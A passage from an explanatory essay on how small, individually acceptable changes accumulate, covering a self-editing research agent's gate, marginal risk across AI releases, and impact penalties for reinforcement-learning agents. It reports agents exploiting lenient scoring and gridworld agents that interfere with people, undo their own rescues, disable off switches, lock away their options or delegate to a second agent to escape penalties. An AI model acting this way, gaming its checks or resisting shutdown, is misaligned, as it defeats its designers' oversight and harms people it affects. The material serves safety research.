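The fourth was deliberately unfavourable to the cautious policies. Every update was 4 points better on both measures than the version in use, so a policy that delayed an update could not catch up. After 20 periods, the software under BABR was about 4 points behind the software under Reset. BABR did better than BAC because it kept finding new benchmarks, which increased its allowance.

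The last set covered changes in patients or diseases. BAC and BABR still worked if the changes affected all versions in the same way. They did badly when the ranking of the versions kept shifting, because a poor update could look better than the current version when it was tested. Drug trials have the same weakness when the comparator's effect changes.

The results support comparing each update with every earlier version, though only under the simulated conditions. Feng and colleagues also concluded that BAC and BABR could not control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of good updates. As one solution, they suggest a thorough expert review every couple of years, with an automatic policy for the updates in between.

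### An AI agent that edits itself

Some AI agents now propose changes to their own instructions and tools, and an automatic gate decides whether to adopt them. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes one such research agent, which worked on fourteen problems in October 2026. The agent cannot alter the kernel, the part of the program that contains the tests. It can propose edits to the rest, including its prompts, its tools and its notes on what has worked.

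The kernel scores each edited version from 0 to 1 on two sets of tasks. It rejects the edit if the score on either set falls by more than 0.03, or if the new version costs more than 1.5 times as much to run as the current one. If the score rises by more than 0.3, the kernel holds the edit for a person to review.

Each of these rules is reasonable for a single edit. Test scores vary by chance, so a gate that allowed no drop in score would reject about half of all harmless edits. A sudden large gain may mean that the agent has found a way to cheat, and Ganesan reports four cases of agents exploiting lenient scoring. But the cost limit is relative to the incumbent, so it moves with every accepted version. If the limit on scores moves in the same way, ten successive edits could lower the score by 0.30 and multiply the cost by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. Nobody would review these losses, because the rules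 require human review only when a single edit raises the score by more than 0.3.

This gate can accept an edit that makes the agent slightly worse, whereas an adoption margin would require each edit to improve the agent by a minimum amount. As a result, nothing limits the number of edits the gate can accept.

Other features of the design make the worst case unlikely. By default, the kernel stops any research run that has spent $4. If the cost limit on edits let the cost of a 50-cent run grow by half with each edit, the run would reach that cap at the sixth edit. The program also keeps all its earlier versions and can start again from an older one. The gate has had little chance to cause drift so far. It has evaluated a playbook that the agent wrote for itself only once, and it rejected that edit as too expensive.

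The remedy from the medical simulations would be easy to add here because old software, unlike an old drug, is still available for testing. If the kernel also required every version to score within 0.03 of the best earlier one, ten edits could lower the measured score by no more than 0.03. The best earlier score may be partly luck, so the kernel would have to retest that version periodically. Cost is harder to handle because a much better agent may be worth several times the original price.

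Some researchers have penalized AI agents for each change they make to their surroundings, measured from a baseline that moves at every step. This can hide the total change, just as judging each policy change only against the one before can.

### Small added risks across AI releases

Companies that release AI models often judge a new model by its *marginal risk*, meaning the danger it adds beyond what people can already do with existing models, search engines and textbooks. This is the right comparison for some decisions. If a model that explains how to make a certain toxin is already free to download, withholding an equally capable one protects almost nobody.

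The International AI Safety Report, a review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has warned that small marginal risks can add up over many releases. Suppose that each new model raises the yearly chance of a serious attack by 0.1 percentage points compared with the models already available. A reviewer may reasonably call this increase negligible. After 20 releases, however, the yearly chance is 2 percentage points higher, and each release has joined the models against which companies judge the next one.

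The baseline shifts even if one company is careful, because it includes other companies' models. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce its decision and judge that relaxing the safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. That last condition still considers only the effect of a single decision. Two companies with the same rule could each relax their safeguards in response to the other's latest release, and each could correctly conclude that it had added very little risk.

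A fixed limit on total risk would prevent this, but someone would have to estimate the total, which is much harder than testing whether a new model is more dangerous than the last one. Also, no single company can settle who should hold back when the limit is near and several companies have models ready to release.

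## AI impact penalties with a fixed baseline, and the offsetting problem

A reviewer can track cumulative drift by comparing every change with a fixed baseline instead of the current policy. AI safety researchers have tested this approach on artificial agents in simulated worlds small enough to show exactly how an agent responds. Their fixed baselines measured accumulated change, but each also gave the agent an incentive for unwanted behavior.

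### Why designers penalise impact

Designers often train an agent by reinforcement learning, in which it learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. An agent rewarded only for carrying a box across a room has no incentive to go around a vase in its path. The designers could subtract reward for broken vases, but they would also have to think of everything else the agent might damage.

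An *impact penalty* replaces that list with a general charge for changing things. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at each time step as

r − β × d(s; s′)

Here r is the task reward, s is the current state of the agent's world, s′ is the baseline state, d is the distance between them, and β is a weight chosen by the designers. Suppose making an omelette is worth 50 points, and walking straight through a vase saves time worth 1 point. If breaking the vase and breaking the eggs each carry a 5-point penalty, the agent walks around the vase but still makes the omelette. A flat ban on irreversible changes would also have ruled out the omelette.

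The weight is hard to set. The agent does nothing if it is too high and does damage if it is too low. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, warn that the useful range can be very small. Designers who start with a high weight and lower it in fixed steps may jump from an idle agent to an unsafe one.

Designers accept this difficulty because they expect to make mistakes in the task reward. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) describes a repeated game in which designers write a reward, watch the agent misbehave and correct the reward. The correction comes too late if a factory robot has already broken expensive equipment. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) proves a version of this argument, showing that an agent that will learn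 its true goal only later does best by balancing the reward it expects now against its ability to pursue a range of possible goals afterwards.

### Three baselines

The *starting-state baseline*, s₀, is the world as it was when the agent began. The *inaction baseline*, sₜ⁽⁰⁾, is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The *stepwise inaction baseline*, sₜ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾, is the world as it would be now if the agent had skipped only its last action.

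Suppose a robot starts work at nine in a kitchen with a bowl of ice on the table. It moves a chair at half past nine. By the time it opens a window at ten, the ice has melted.

| State at ten | Ice | Chair | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | Melted | Moved | Open |
| Starting-state baseline | Frozen | In its old place | Closed |
| Inaction baseline | Melted | In its old place | Closed |
| Stepwise inaction baseline | Melted | Moved | Closed |

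With the starting-state baseline, the robot is penalized for all three differences, including the ice, which would have melted anyway. With the inaction baseline, it is penalized for the chair and the window, and with the stepwise baseline, only for the window. The starting-state and inaction baselines count as fixed here because the robot's actions can't change them. The stepwise baseline, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli introduced, is a rolling one.

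### Two ways to measure distance

The simplest measure of distance, *unreachability*, is how hard it would be for the agent to get back to the baseline state. But once the agent has broken one vase, it can never get back, so it already receives the maximum penalty, and the penalty gives it no reason to avoid breaking the next hundred.

*Relative reachability* counts how many possible states the agent has put out of reach. If the quickest route from state x to state y takes N steps, the reachability of y from x is R(x; y) = γᴺ, where γ is a number such as 0.99. A state three steps away then has a reachability of about 0.97, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. The distance is the average loss of reachability across all the states in the set S:

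d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Suppose a room holds three vases, each either intact or broken, which gives eight possible states. Set γ to 1, so every state the agent can reach counts equally. At the start, the agent can reach all eight. After it breaks one vase, it can reach only the four in which that vase is broken, so the distance is 4/8. After it breaks all three, it can reach only one state, and the distance is 7/8.

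*Attainable utility* uses a set of other goals that the agent might have had. Let V_g(s) be the most reward the agent could collect from state s if its goal were g. The distance is the average change in this figure over the set G of goals:

d(s; s′) = (1/|G|) × Σ |V_g(s′) − V_g(s)|

If an action lowers what the agent could achieve on one goal from 0.8 to 0.5 and raises it on another from 0.4 to 0.9, the distance is (0.3 + 0.5)/2 = 0.4. Turner and colleagues generated the goals at random and found that as few as five were enough to discourage side effects in their tests.

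Attainable utility counts gains as well as losses because an agent that avoids being switched off keeps its ability to pursue almost any goal, and counting only losses would not discourage this. Designers can count only losses, or both gains and losses, with either measure, and the choice turned out to matter.

### The gridworld experiments

In a 2019 revision of their 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues compared the three baselines in gridworlds, simple simulations in which an agent moves one square at a time or stays put. The agent learned by tabular Q-learning, keeping a table of the reward it expected from each action in each state and correcting the entries as it trained. Training lasted 10,000 episodes, and the share of random moves fell steadily from 100% to zero over the first 9,000. The researchers averaged the results over 20 runs with different random seeds. They gave each agent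 a score it could not observe, where 1 meant the behaviour they wanted and 0 the unsafe behaviour.

The table gives the results for relative reachability with γ = 0.99, counting only losses.

| World | No penalty | Starting-state baseline | Inaction baseline | Stepwise baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 0.8 | 0 | Near 1 | Near 1 |
| Vase | 0.98 | High | 0 | High |
| Box | 0 | Near 1 | Near 1 | Near 1 |

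For each penalty, the researchers tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one with the best hidden score. Designers outside a laboratory wouldn't have that score, so the penalties may work somewhat less well for them than the successes suggest. The failures are more convincing, since none of the eight weights prevented them.

The Box world tests the distance measure, because all the baselines except the stepwise one are identical in it. A box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can take a short route by pushing the box down into a corner, where it stays stuck, or a slightly longer route by pushing it to the right. An agent with no penalty took the short route. So did every agent with an unreachability penalty, because either push makes the starting state unreachable and incurs the maximum penalty. Agents with a relative reachability or attainable utility penalty took the longer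 route, because a box in the corner rules out more states and goals.

### Sushi and interference

In the Sushi world, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry person, who eats it when it arrives. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and can reach it in the same number of steps whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. With no penalty, the agent usually left the dish alone and scored 0.8.

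With a starting-state baseline and either relative reachability or attainable utility, the agent took the sushi off the belt and scored 0. If the person eats the sushi, the agent can no longer reach any state in which the dish is full, and it is penalised for that loss although it did not cause it. The agent avoids the penalty by stopping the person from eating, a behaviour researchers call *interference*. The inaction baseline prevents this, because the person also eats the sushi in the world where the agent does nothing.

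Later experiments support this explanation. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues gave an agent extra reward for remaining able to complete possible future tasks. The agent took the sushi in every episode, but never took it when they counted only the tasks it could also have completed after doing nothing. When a neural network estimated the extra reward, the same change reduced the average number of interferences per episode from 0.64 to 0.05.

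### The rescued vase

In the Vase world, the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off the belt, and each episode lasts 20 steps. With no penalty, the agent scored 0.98. With the inaction baseline and the measure in the table, it took the vase off, collected the reward, and then put the vase back on the belt to break. This is *offsetting*, in which an agent undoes or counterbalances its own earlier effects to return to the baseline.

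Suppose the agent rescues the vase at the third step and then loses 2 points for every step on which its world differs from the baseline, where the vase is broken or about to be. If it leaves the vase safe, it loses 34 points over 17 steps and keeps 16 of its 50. If it puts the vase back, and the vase breaks three steps after the rescue, it loses only 6 points and keeps 44. A weight ten times smaller reduces the losses to 3.4 and 0.6 points, but the agent still keeps more points by putting the vase back.

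With the stepwise baseline, the agent receives a penalty once, when it takes the vase off the belt. The safe vase then becomes part of the baseline, so leaving it alone adds no penalty and putting it back on the belt would add a new one. Every impact penalty that used this baseline did well in the Vase world.

One version of relative reachability, which set γ to 1 and counted only losses, avoided offsetting even with the inaction baseline. An agent that has rescued a vase can still break it, so it has not lost access to any state and the distance is zero. But this version failed in a fourth world, where the agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise end the episode before it reached its goal. Agents penalized for gains as well as losses left the switch alone but put the vase back on the belt. With the inaction baseline, none of the distance measures that Krakovna and colleagues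 tested succeeded in all four worlds.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli found the same pattern using attainable utility in similar worlds. Their agent with an inaction baseline put the vase back, and the one with a starting-state baseline blocked a pallet moving towards a person. The stepwise version did neither. An agent with no penalty didn't either, so the penalties had caused both problems.

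### Harmful and useful offsetting

Putting the vase back is harmful because it defeats the purpose of the task. In a common thought experiment with higher stakes, an agent cures cancer, then kills as many people as the cure has saved, so that the population matches what it would have been without the cure.

Other offsetting is desirable. In an example from *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, an agent has to open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The vase would have survived if the agent had stayed at home and done nothing, so the inaction baseline gives the agent a reason to close the door. The stepwise baseline removes this incentive along with the harmful one, which is part of its wider difficulty with delayed effects.

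Whether undoing an effect is helpful or harmful depends on the purpose of the task, so the agent cannot tell from the physical action alone. Suppose a robot moves a parked car so that a machine can sweep the street. Putting the car back afterwards is helpful. If the robot moved the car because the street was about to flood, putting it back would ruin the car, even though the robot's movements would be the same.

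Lindner and colleagues attribute harmful offsetting to how designers write rewards. Designers usually reward a sign that the task is complete, such as the vase leaving the belt, and seldom reward the consequences that made the task worth doing, such as still having a vase the next day. Those consequences then affect the agent's score only as departures from the baseline, which lower the score.

### Rewarding a task that stays done

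In 2020 Krakovna and colleagues recommended keeping the inaction baseline and changing the task reward. Designers would give the agent 1 point in every state where the vase is intact, rather than a single reward for taking it off the belt. If the penalty for the rescued vase is 0.2 points a step, the agent gains 0.8 points a step by keeping it safe and nothing once it is broken. The agent still has a reason to close the front door, because the reward for shopping does not depend on leaving the door open.

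The proposal divides the work sensibly, because designers can reasonably be expected to describe the task but cannot list everything an agent should leave alone. However, the experiments in the 2020 paper did not test the idea. The agent did not earn its reward in any of their worlds by preventing something that would otherwise have happened, so it had no such achievement to undo.

A variant restarts the inaction baseline from the current state whenever the agent earns a reward. After the agent is rewarded for the rescue, the baseline includes the safe vase but not the open door, because opening the door earned nothing. This works only if rewards are rare, because an agent rewarded at every step would be back to a rolling baseline.

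Lindner and colleagues raised three objections to rewarding completed states. One is that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore other harm. Suppose the only safe place for the vase blocks a fire exit, which adds 0.5 points a step to the penalty. The agent still gains a net 0.3 points a step by leaving the vase there.

They also pointed out that many tasks have no finished state to reward. A system that runs a chemical plant, for example, earns its reward bit by bit as it produces.

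Their last objection is that an agent that earns a point for every step the vase remains intact has a reason to prevent its own shutdown, since it would lose future points. If it got all its reward for a rescue at once, it would have nothing more to gain from that task by staying on. A distance measure that counts gains might discourage the agent from preventing shutdown, but the penalty would have to outweigh all the reward still to come.

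### Has later work solved the problem?

Lindner and colleagues concluded in 2021 that offsetting was unsolved and that the field needed a new baseline. They suggested using a diagram of causes and effects to separate the effects an agent should leave in place from those it may undo. The vase survives because the agent completed its task, so the agent should not reverse that outcome. The open door is not a result of reaching the shop, so the agent may close it. Designers would need an accurate diagram of the agent's world, and Lindner and colleagues did not know how to extend the idea to tasks without a clear goal state.

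*All's Well That Ends Well* (2022) describes penalties whose total depends only on the agent's final impact. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, explain that each increase in distance from the baseline adds to the penalty and each decrease subtracts from it. If opening a door adds 3 to the distance and closing it subtracts 3, the two roughly cancel, so the agent can have a temporary effect with almost no net penalty. But if the agent has rescued a vase and the distance still counts the rescue at the end of the episode, the agent can avoid the remaining penalty by breaking the vase before then.

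Naiff and Goel still listed offsetting as a weakness of the inaction baseline, and suggested a compromise in which the agent plans for a limited period and compares the result with doing nothing over that period alone. The agent would then have a reason to close a door it had just opened, but not to undo last year's work. They considered offsetting more dangerous after a long delay, because people may have made decisions that rely on the earlier change. Their compromise can still reward harmful offsetting within the period, and it doesn't count any effect that appears after the period ends.

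More recent designs have mostly avoided the question by using a stepwise comparison. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) adopts the stepwise inaction baseline so that the agent is not penalized repeatedly for one action. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, ranks a form of attainable utility above the task reward, so no amount of success at the task can justify a large impact. In the paper's single-step version, doing nothing leaves the world unchanged, so the baseline is the current state.

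Researchers evaluating agents built from language models have instead mostly looked for unwanted changes, according to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026). *HarvestBench* (2026), for example, measures whether an agent will spend extra fuel to avoid killing animals that its instructions never mention. Such tests can reveal harmful behaviour, but they don't show which baseline a penalty should use.

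### Knowing what would have happened

The inaction baseline also requires knowing what the world would be like if the agent had never acted, which nobody can observe. In their 2019 gridworld experiments, Krakovna and colleagues gave the agent a perfect model of its world so that it could calculate that.

Random events make the comparison with the baseline harder. Suppose a person walks into a room and knocks over a vase one time in ten. The agent should not stop the person from breaking the vase on that visit, and it should not break the vase itself on the other nine. It cannot work out which case it is in from an average over all ten visits. A simulator can replay the same random events with and without the agent, but *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* leaves open how to do this in the real world.

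Lindner and colleagues note that in a chaotic system, such as the weather, even an ordinary action can make the later state very different from the inaction baseline. The agent then receives a large penalty for almost anything it does. The baseline may also be unsafe. If an agent takes over a moving car from a human driver, doing nothing from that point on would probably lead to a crash, yet careful driving counts as a departure from the baseline.

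### The same problem in an institution

An institution can rarely estimate what would have happened without its reforms, so its fixed baseline is more likely to be a past state. If a rule limits its net change from that state, the institution can face the same incentives as the agent in the Vase world.

Suppose a city had 10,000 parking spaces in 2020, and its charter requires the total to stay within 500 of that number. The council removes 500 spaces beside schools, which makes the streets safer for children. Later it wants to remove another 300 to make room for a bus lane, so it must first add 300 elsewhere. The cheapest way is to repaint spaces beside the schools, which keeps the council within its limit but undoes some of the safety improvement.

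The AI can also offset one harmful change with an unrelated one. If it lets a developer pave a park for 400 new parking spaces and then removes 400 spaces reserved for disabled drivers, the path length is 800 spaces, but the measured displacement is zero because the total number of spaces hasn't changed. Both changes leave residents worse off. Some environmental permits deliberately allow trades of this general kind.

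Relative reachability prevents such a trade when it counts only losses, because a gain in one state cannot cancel a loss in another. The council could copy this by setting separate limits for parks, school streets and disabled parking. But these limits would protect only the things the council had thought to list, and general impact penalties were originally meant to avoid the need for such a list.

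## AI impact penalties with a stepwise baseline, and what they miss

The stepwise baseline avoids offsetting because, as Krakovna and colleagues explain, the agent is penalized for each change only once, at the same step at which it earns any reward for it. Undoing the change later doesn't remove that penalty. Under an inaction baseline, the penalty repeats for as long as the change lasts, so the agent can reduce the total by undoing its work.

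With a stepwise baseline, designers can calculate the penalty from only the previous state and the last action, which suits standard reinforcement learning methods. With an inaction baseline, they also need to know how long the agent has been running. The drawback of the stepwise method is that the penalty treats the changed world as the new baseline after every action and uses no earlier history, so it cannot measure how far the world has moved from its starting state.

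### Effects that arrive later

Suppose an agent drops a vase from a tall building and the vase takes three steps to fall. At each step, the baseline is the world in which the agent skipped only its latest action. Just after the drop, the vase is in the air, while in the baseline it is still in the agent's hand. It is intact in both, so a direct comparison of the two states shows only that the vase has moved. When the vase hits the ground, it breaks in the baseline too, so the agent is never penalized for breaking it.

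Designers address this with *inaction rollouts*, which forecast what will happen if the agent does nothing from now on. One rollout starts from the actual state and another from the baseline state. The vase breaks in the first and survives in the second, so the agent incurs the penalty when it lets go. The rollouts require a model of what happens when the agent is idle, but not of everything it might do.

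Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli compared the forecasts at a single later step, which misses anything that happens after it. Krakovna and colleagues compare the whole forecasts but give later steps less weight. They define the rollout value of a state as

RV = (1 − γ) × (V₀ + γV₁ + γ²V₂ + …)

Here Vₖ is the agent's ability to achieve some goal after k steps of doing nothing, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. Let V be 1 while the vase is intact and 0 once it breaks. The rollout value is then 1 if the vase survives and 1 − γᵏ if it breaks after k steps, so the difference is γᵏ. With γ = 0.99, the difference is 0.97 for a breakage three steps away, 0.37 for one 100 steps away and less than 0.01 for one 500 steps away. The penalty for a sufficiently slow harm is therefore close to zero.

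### The red light

With rollouts, the agent is penalized for a delayed effect when it sets the effect in motion, so it then has no reason to prevent the effect. Suppose an agent must drive along a straight road and earns a reward on arrival. Once the car has accelerated, it keeps a constant speed unless the agent acts. A pedestrian is crossing ahead at a red light. The agent should accelerate, brake at the light and then drive on.

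When the agent accelerates, the forecast from the actual state shows the car hitting the pedestrian, and the forecast from the baseline shows a parked car. The agent therefore receives the penalty for the collision immediately. One step later, the moving car is part of the baseline, so driving through the light adds no penalty. Braking doesn't remove the earlier penalty. If the distance measure counts gains as well as losses, braking adds a second penalty, because it changes what would have happened by default.

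In the table, arriving is worth 100 points, the penalty for a collision is 60, and waiting at the light deducts 1. For simplicity, the collision is the only impact that matters, and under the inaction baseline its penalty applies once, if it happens.

| Plan | Stepwise, losses only | Stepwise, gains and losses | Inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive through the light | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Brake, wait and drive on | 39 | −21 | 99 |
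| Stay parked | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A heavier penalty doesn't solve the problem. If the penalty were 150, the agent with a stepwise baseline would stay parked, because it would be penalized for a collision even if it planned to brake. The agent with an inaction baseline would still drive safely and score 99.

Rollouts can also penalize an agent for driving well. Krakovna raised this problem in the discussion of a 2020 post by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*. On a winding road, a car whose driver does nothing will crash at the next bend. The agent prevents that crash each time it turns the wheel, so it may be penalized at every bend for staying on the road. It would not be penalized for this under an inaction baseline that began with the car parked.

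### A hundred small gains

Effects can also accumulate without any delay. Suppose each action earns an agent 2 points and leaves it with 1% more power (the ability to pursue a wide range of goals) than doing nothing at that step would have. If the penalty is 1 point for each 1%, every action is worth taking. After 100 actions the agent has 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7, times its original power, although each comparison with doing nothing showed a gain of only 1%.

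The agent has accumulated 100 penalty points by then, but this total doesn't limit where it ends up, because the penalty depends on path length. If the penalty counts losses as well as gains, an agent that gained 1% fifty times and gave up each gain would also accumulate about 100 points, and would finish where it started.

The total penalty would limit the agent's power only if the available reward were limited. If the whole task offered 30 points, the reward would cover the penalties for at most 30 such gains, and the agent would end up with about 35% more power. Here the agent earns 2 points with every action, so its reward always covers the next penalty.

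With an inaction baseline and the same penalty rate, the agent would lose 1 point for its first 1% gain at each of the 100 steps, or 100 points in total. It would refuse the action, which is worth only 2. Designers could make the stepwise agent refuse too by raising its penalty to 3 points for each 1%. But the stepwise baseline penalizes a change only once, however long it lasts, so the agent would also refuse to open a door for one step if that changed its power by 1% and earned 2 points. An agent with an inaction baseline at the original rate would open the door, lose 1 point and then close it.

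How designers scale the penalty also matters. If the agent lost 1 point for each gain equal to 1% of its *original* power, the penalty per action would grow as the agent's power compounded. The penalty for the 71st action would be slightly more than the 2 points the action earned, so the agent would stop at about twice its original power.

One version of Alex Turner's attainable utility penalty divides each change by what the agent could achieve after doing nothing, so a gain of a given size is penalized less as the agent grows more powerful. Turner noticed this and proposed dividing instead by what the agent would lose if it skipped one step of its best plan. For an agent following its best plan, however, that loss is almost the same as the gain in the numerator, so the two cancel and each step receives about the same penalty however much power it adds.

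A stepwise penalty has one advantage over a step cap. As Turner showed, an agent can't lower its total penalty by splitting a change into smaller ones, because moving from 100 to 110 in ten steps involves at least as much total change as moving there in one.

That protection disappears if the penalty ignores small changes. Nayebi suggests two ways to adjust the penalty so that even a slight impact can outweigh the task reward, and they have opposite effects on splitting a change into smaller steps. One subtracts a margin from the impact of each step and penalizes only the remainder. With a margin of 0.01, a hundred steps with an impact of 0.01 each receive no penalty, while a single step with an impact of 1 receives a penalty of 0.99. The other rounds each impact up to the next multiple of a fixed amount. If that amount is 0.05, five steps of 0.01 receive a total penalty of 0.25, while one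 step of 0.05 receives a penalty of only 0.05.

### Turner's impact budget

In 2018 Turner proposed a version of the penalty that would limit the total. The designers first choose a tiny standard action, such as making one paperclip, and use its penalty as the unit of impact. They then give the agent a budget of N units. The agent scores each plan as

task utility − total penalty / (N × unit)

Task utility lies between 0 and 1, so a plan that uses more than N units scores below zero. Doing nothing scores at least zero, so the agent never chooses a plan that exceeds the budget. If N is 10 and each 1% gain in power uses half a unit, the agent can make at most 20 gains, which compound to about 22% more power.

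An agent that makes a new plan at every step could still exceed its impact budget if each plan starts with a full one. In Turner's example, pressing a button uses a tenth of the budget, and the agent expects to gain half a point from it. If the agent kept being unlucky, it would go on pressing, because each new plan would ignore the earlier presses. Turner therefore subtracted all past penalties from the score of any plan that involves acting, which preserves the history that the stepwise baseline discards.

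The budget covers gross change, so undoing an effect uses up more of it. This prevents harmful offsetting, but it also discourages the agent from closing a door it has opened. The running total resets at the end of each period, and Turner suggested periods of 100 years. He acknowledged that an agent might delay an impact until after the reset.

Turner advised designers to start with a very small impact budget and raise it slowly until the agent does something useful. He later calculated how much warning this would give them, assuming that every catastrophic plan has at least ten times the impact of any acceptable one and that the best acceptable plan is worth at least 0.3 more than the worst. Under those assumptions, the agent will choose an acceptable plan at some budget, and the designers would have to at least triple that budget before it could choose a catastrophic one. This helps only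 if they stop in time and the measure does give catastrophes such high scores.

The simpler penalty in Turner's later work has a fixed weight instead of a budget, and carries nothing over from earlier steps.

### Agents that restrict their own options

Attainable utility depends on what an agent *could* do, so an agent can lower its penalty by limiting its own options. Armstrong illustrated this with a robot that is rewarded for reaching a blue button. The penalty depends on the robot's ability to reach a red button, which it has no reason to press.

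Suppose the robot's ability to reach the red button is 0.9ⁿ when the button is n steps away. The direct route to the blue button takes the robot from seven steps away from the red button to three, then back to seven. Its ability rises from 0.48 to 0.73 and falls again, so a stepwise baseline gives it a penalty of 0.25 twice, or 0.50 in total. Now suppose the robot can first lock itself out of the area around the red button, so that reaching it would take 33 steps. Its ability falls once, from 0.48 to 0.03, for a penalty of 0.45. It can then take the direct route without further penalty.

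Armstrong calls this *time-inconsistency*, because the robot has a reason to bind its future self. Such an agent might also give up something useful in exchange for a restriction that doesn't help with its task.

The starting-state and inaction baselines create the same problem in a different form. In this example, both compare the robot's ability with the 0.48 it would have had if it had never moved, so the robot would benefit from a restriction that kept its ability at 0.48 while it walked past the red button. With the stepwise baseline, it benefits from making its ability fluctuate less.

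Whether this is inconsistency depends on how designers describe the restriction. If they treat the lock as an ordinary part of the world, the robot's preferences never change and it scores better when the lock is on, but it still behaves in the same unwanted way.

### Delegating to a second agent

Armstrong's post also shows that a stepwise penalty can become completely ineffective if an agent can build another agent. The penalty restricts only what the original agent does, so the new agent can pursue the same goal without restriction. In a world without chance events, this is true for every distance measure. An inaction baseline can avoid the problem if the measure tracks general features of the world rather than one agent's abilities, because the original agent is then penalized for whatever the new agent changes.

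Krakovna replied that a stepwise penalty without rollouts doesn't cover any delayed effects, with or without a second agent. With rollouts, the forecast includes what the new agent would do, so the original agent may be penalized for creating it. Designers could choose the goals in the impact measure so that the new agent's actions would affect at least one of them. Armstrong answered that this single penalty might still be smaller than the penalty for any other useful plan, since the new agent would face no further penalty. Krakovna agreed that designers would have to compare those penalties, but said the claim was only that delegation doesn't avoid the penalty entirely.

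Nayebi has a separate rule for delegation, which requires any agent that the original creates to inherit the original's values. This rule would be hard to enforce after an attacker had altered an agent. Nayebi also proves that no procedure can determine, for every possible agent, whether it will ever break the rules, although checks over a limited period are feasible.

### Does recent work measure the total?

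Researchers still use the stepwise baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* places agents in small grids where they can smash water vats to shorten their route or rescue someone trapped inside. In the simplest grid, which has nobody to rescue, 99% of the vats survived under the full method and 4% survived when the agent received only its task reward. When the weights were too low, the agent smashed vats to take a shortcut.

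Counting the surviving vats measures total damage, but each smashed vat is a large, permanent change in a short episode. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether many changes, each too small for the penalty to deter, can add up.

*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) uses a similar comparison to decide which of an AI agent's actions, such as payments, emails and software releases, need a price. An action needs one if it changes certain outside systems compared with doing nothing at that point, and the agent cannot freely undo the change within set limits on time and cost. The test applies to one action at a time, so it could miss a hundred database edits that the agent could undo individually within those limits but not all together.

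Some research instead compares an agent's overall performance with a fixed reference, such as the result with no optimisation or the expected result of always leaving the decision to a person. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) contrasts this approach with work on side effects, which uses baselines to measure and restrain impact. Comparing overall performance with a fixed reference could reveal a bad overall result even if every step looked harmless.

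Nayebi comes closest to combining a stepwise penalty with a measure of accumulated effects. The multi-step version of that design adds a "control meter" that rises from 0 to 1 as people lose control of the agent. Each action raises the meter by an amount the designers set according to the action's risk, plus or minus random noise. If every action added 0.01, the meter would reach 1 in about 100 actions.

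Nayebi's definition of a safe agent rules this out by forbidding any action that would raise the expected meter reading above what it would be if the agent did nothing. Each step's allowance is zero, so the allowances cannot add up, and only chance can push the meter higher. But the guarantee against chance is very weak over long periods. If the agent behaves safely for T rounds, the probability that the meter ever passes a level λ is at most e^(−λ²/2T). For 100 rounds and a level of 0.5, that limit is 99.9%. The meter is also used only in the proof and doesn't affect the agent's reward. To use it in practice, designers would have to know how much control each action takes away.

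## Cumulative budgets

A cumulative budget limits the total change across a series of steps, which neither a step cap nor a stepwise penalty does. Turner's impact budget was an early version for AI agents. Whoever sets the budget has to decide whether changes in opposite directions cancel out.

### Net and gross budgets

A *net* budget limits how far a policy can move from its starting point, so reversing a change frees room for new ones. Under a *gross* budget, which limits the total size of all changes, a reversal uses up room like any other change.

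| Step | Proposal | Net loss so far (hectares) | Gross change so far (hectares) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fell 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | Fell 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | Plant 4 | 4 | 12 |
| 4 | Fell 5 | 9 | 17 |
| 5 | Plant 3 | 6 | 20 |
| 6 | Fell 4 | 10 | 24 |
| 7 | Plant 5 | 5 | 29 |
| 8 | Fell 5 | 10 | 34 |
| 9 | Plant 5 | 5 | 39 |
| 10 | Fell 5 | 10 | 44 |

A net budget of 10 hectares allows all ten steps. By the end, the council has felled 27 hectares of old trees and planted 17 hectares of saplings. It could go on planting five hectares and felling five until no old forest was left. The council gains from planting because it can then fell more, much as AI agents with an inaction baseline lowered their penalty by putting a rescued vase back on the belt.

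A gross budget of 20 hectares stops the series after step 5, when the council has felled 13 hectares. Planting can't offset felling under this budget, but the budget also blocks the planting in steps 7 and 9. If a storm then flattened part of the forest, the council couldn't replant it within the budget.

The council could instead count only felling and give no credit for planting. With a budget of 10 hectares, it would then approve the first two steps and all the planting, and refuse every later proposal to fell. This works well for trees, where everyone agrees which changes are losses, but people often disagree about that in a tax code or a welfare system.

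A net budget makes most sense when the things it counts are interchangeable. One tonne of sulphur dioxide is much like another, but a sapling doesn't replace an old oak. Nobody can take back a disclosed secret, so privacy researchers add up the leaks and subtract nothing for later restraint.

### How privacy losses add up

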